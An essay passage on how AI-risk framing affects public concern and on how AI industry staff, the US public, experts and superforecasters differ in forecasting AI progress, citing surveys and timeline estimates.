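Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim about distraction in experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, published in 2025. People who had read about AI's threat to human survival became more worried about it, but no less worried about AI's present harms, which concerned them more in any case. The experiments did not cover politicians or wealthy donors, who have limited time and money and may well neglect one problem for the other.

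### Who expects what

People in the AI industry are much more likely than those outside it to expect very rapid progress. *The AI expectations gap*, published in October 2026, reports surveys of Anthropic's staff and the American public that the company conducted that August. Of the staff who responded, 91 per cent thought AI would be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 per cent of adults in the United States. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, so they differed mainly in how fast they expected it to improve.

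The staff see new models before anyone else, which is a reason to take their expectations seriously. But people who expected little from the technology would have been less likely to apply to an AI company. The survey cannot separate the effects of knowledge, enthusiasm and self-interest.

The Forecasting Research Institute questioned people with less at stake. In April and May 2026, it asked experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions, when AI would outperform highly skilled professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. This is a much harder test than a single great discovery, so the answers do not contradict those of Anthropic's staff. Both groups answered before most of the year's mathematical breakthroughs.

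None of these people had to believe in salvation, uploading or posthumans to give their answers. The superforecasters' date is only two years later than Kurzweil's 2045, although he was predicting something far stranger, that people would merge with machines. Only a few hundred people on mailing lists once expected machines to surpass human professionals within a few decades, but this is now an ordinary professional forecast.
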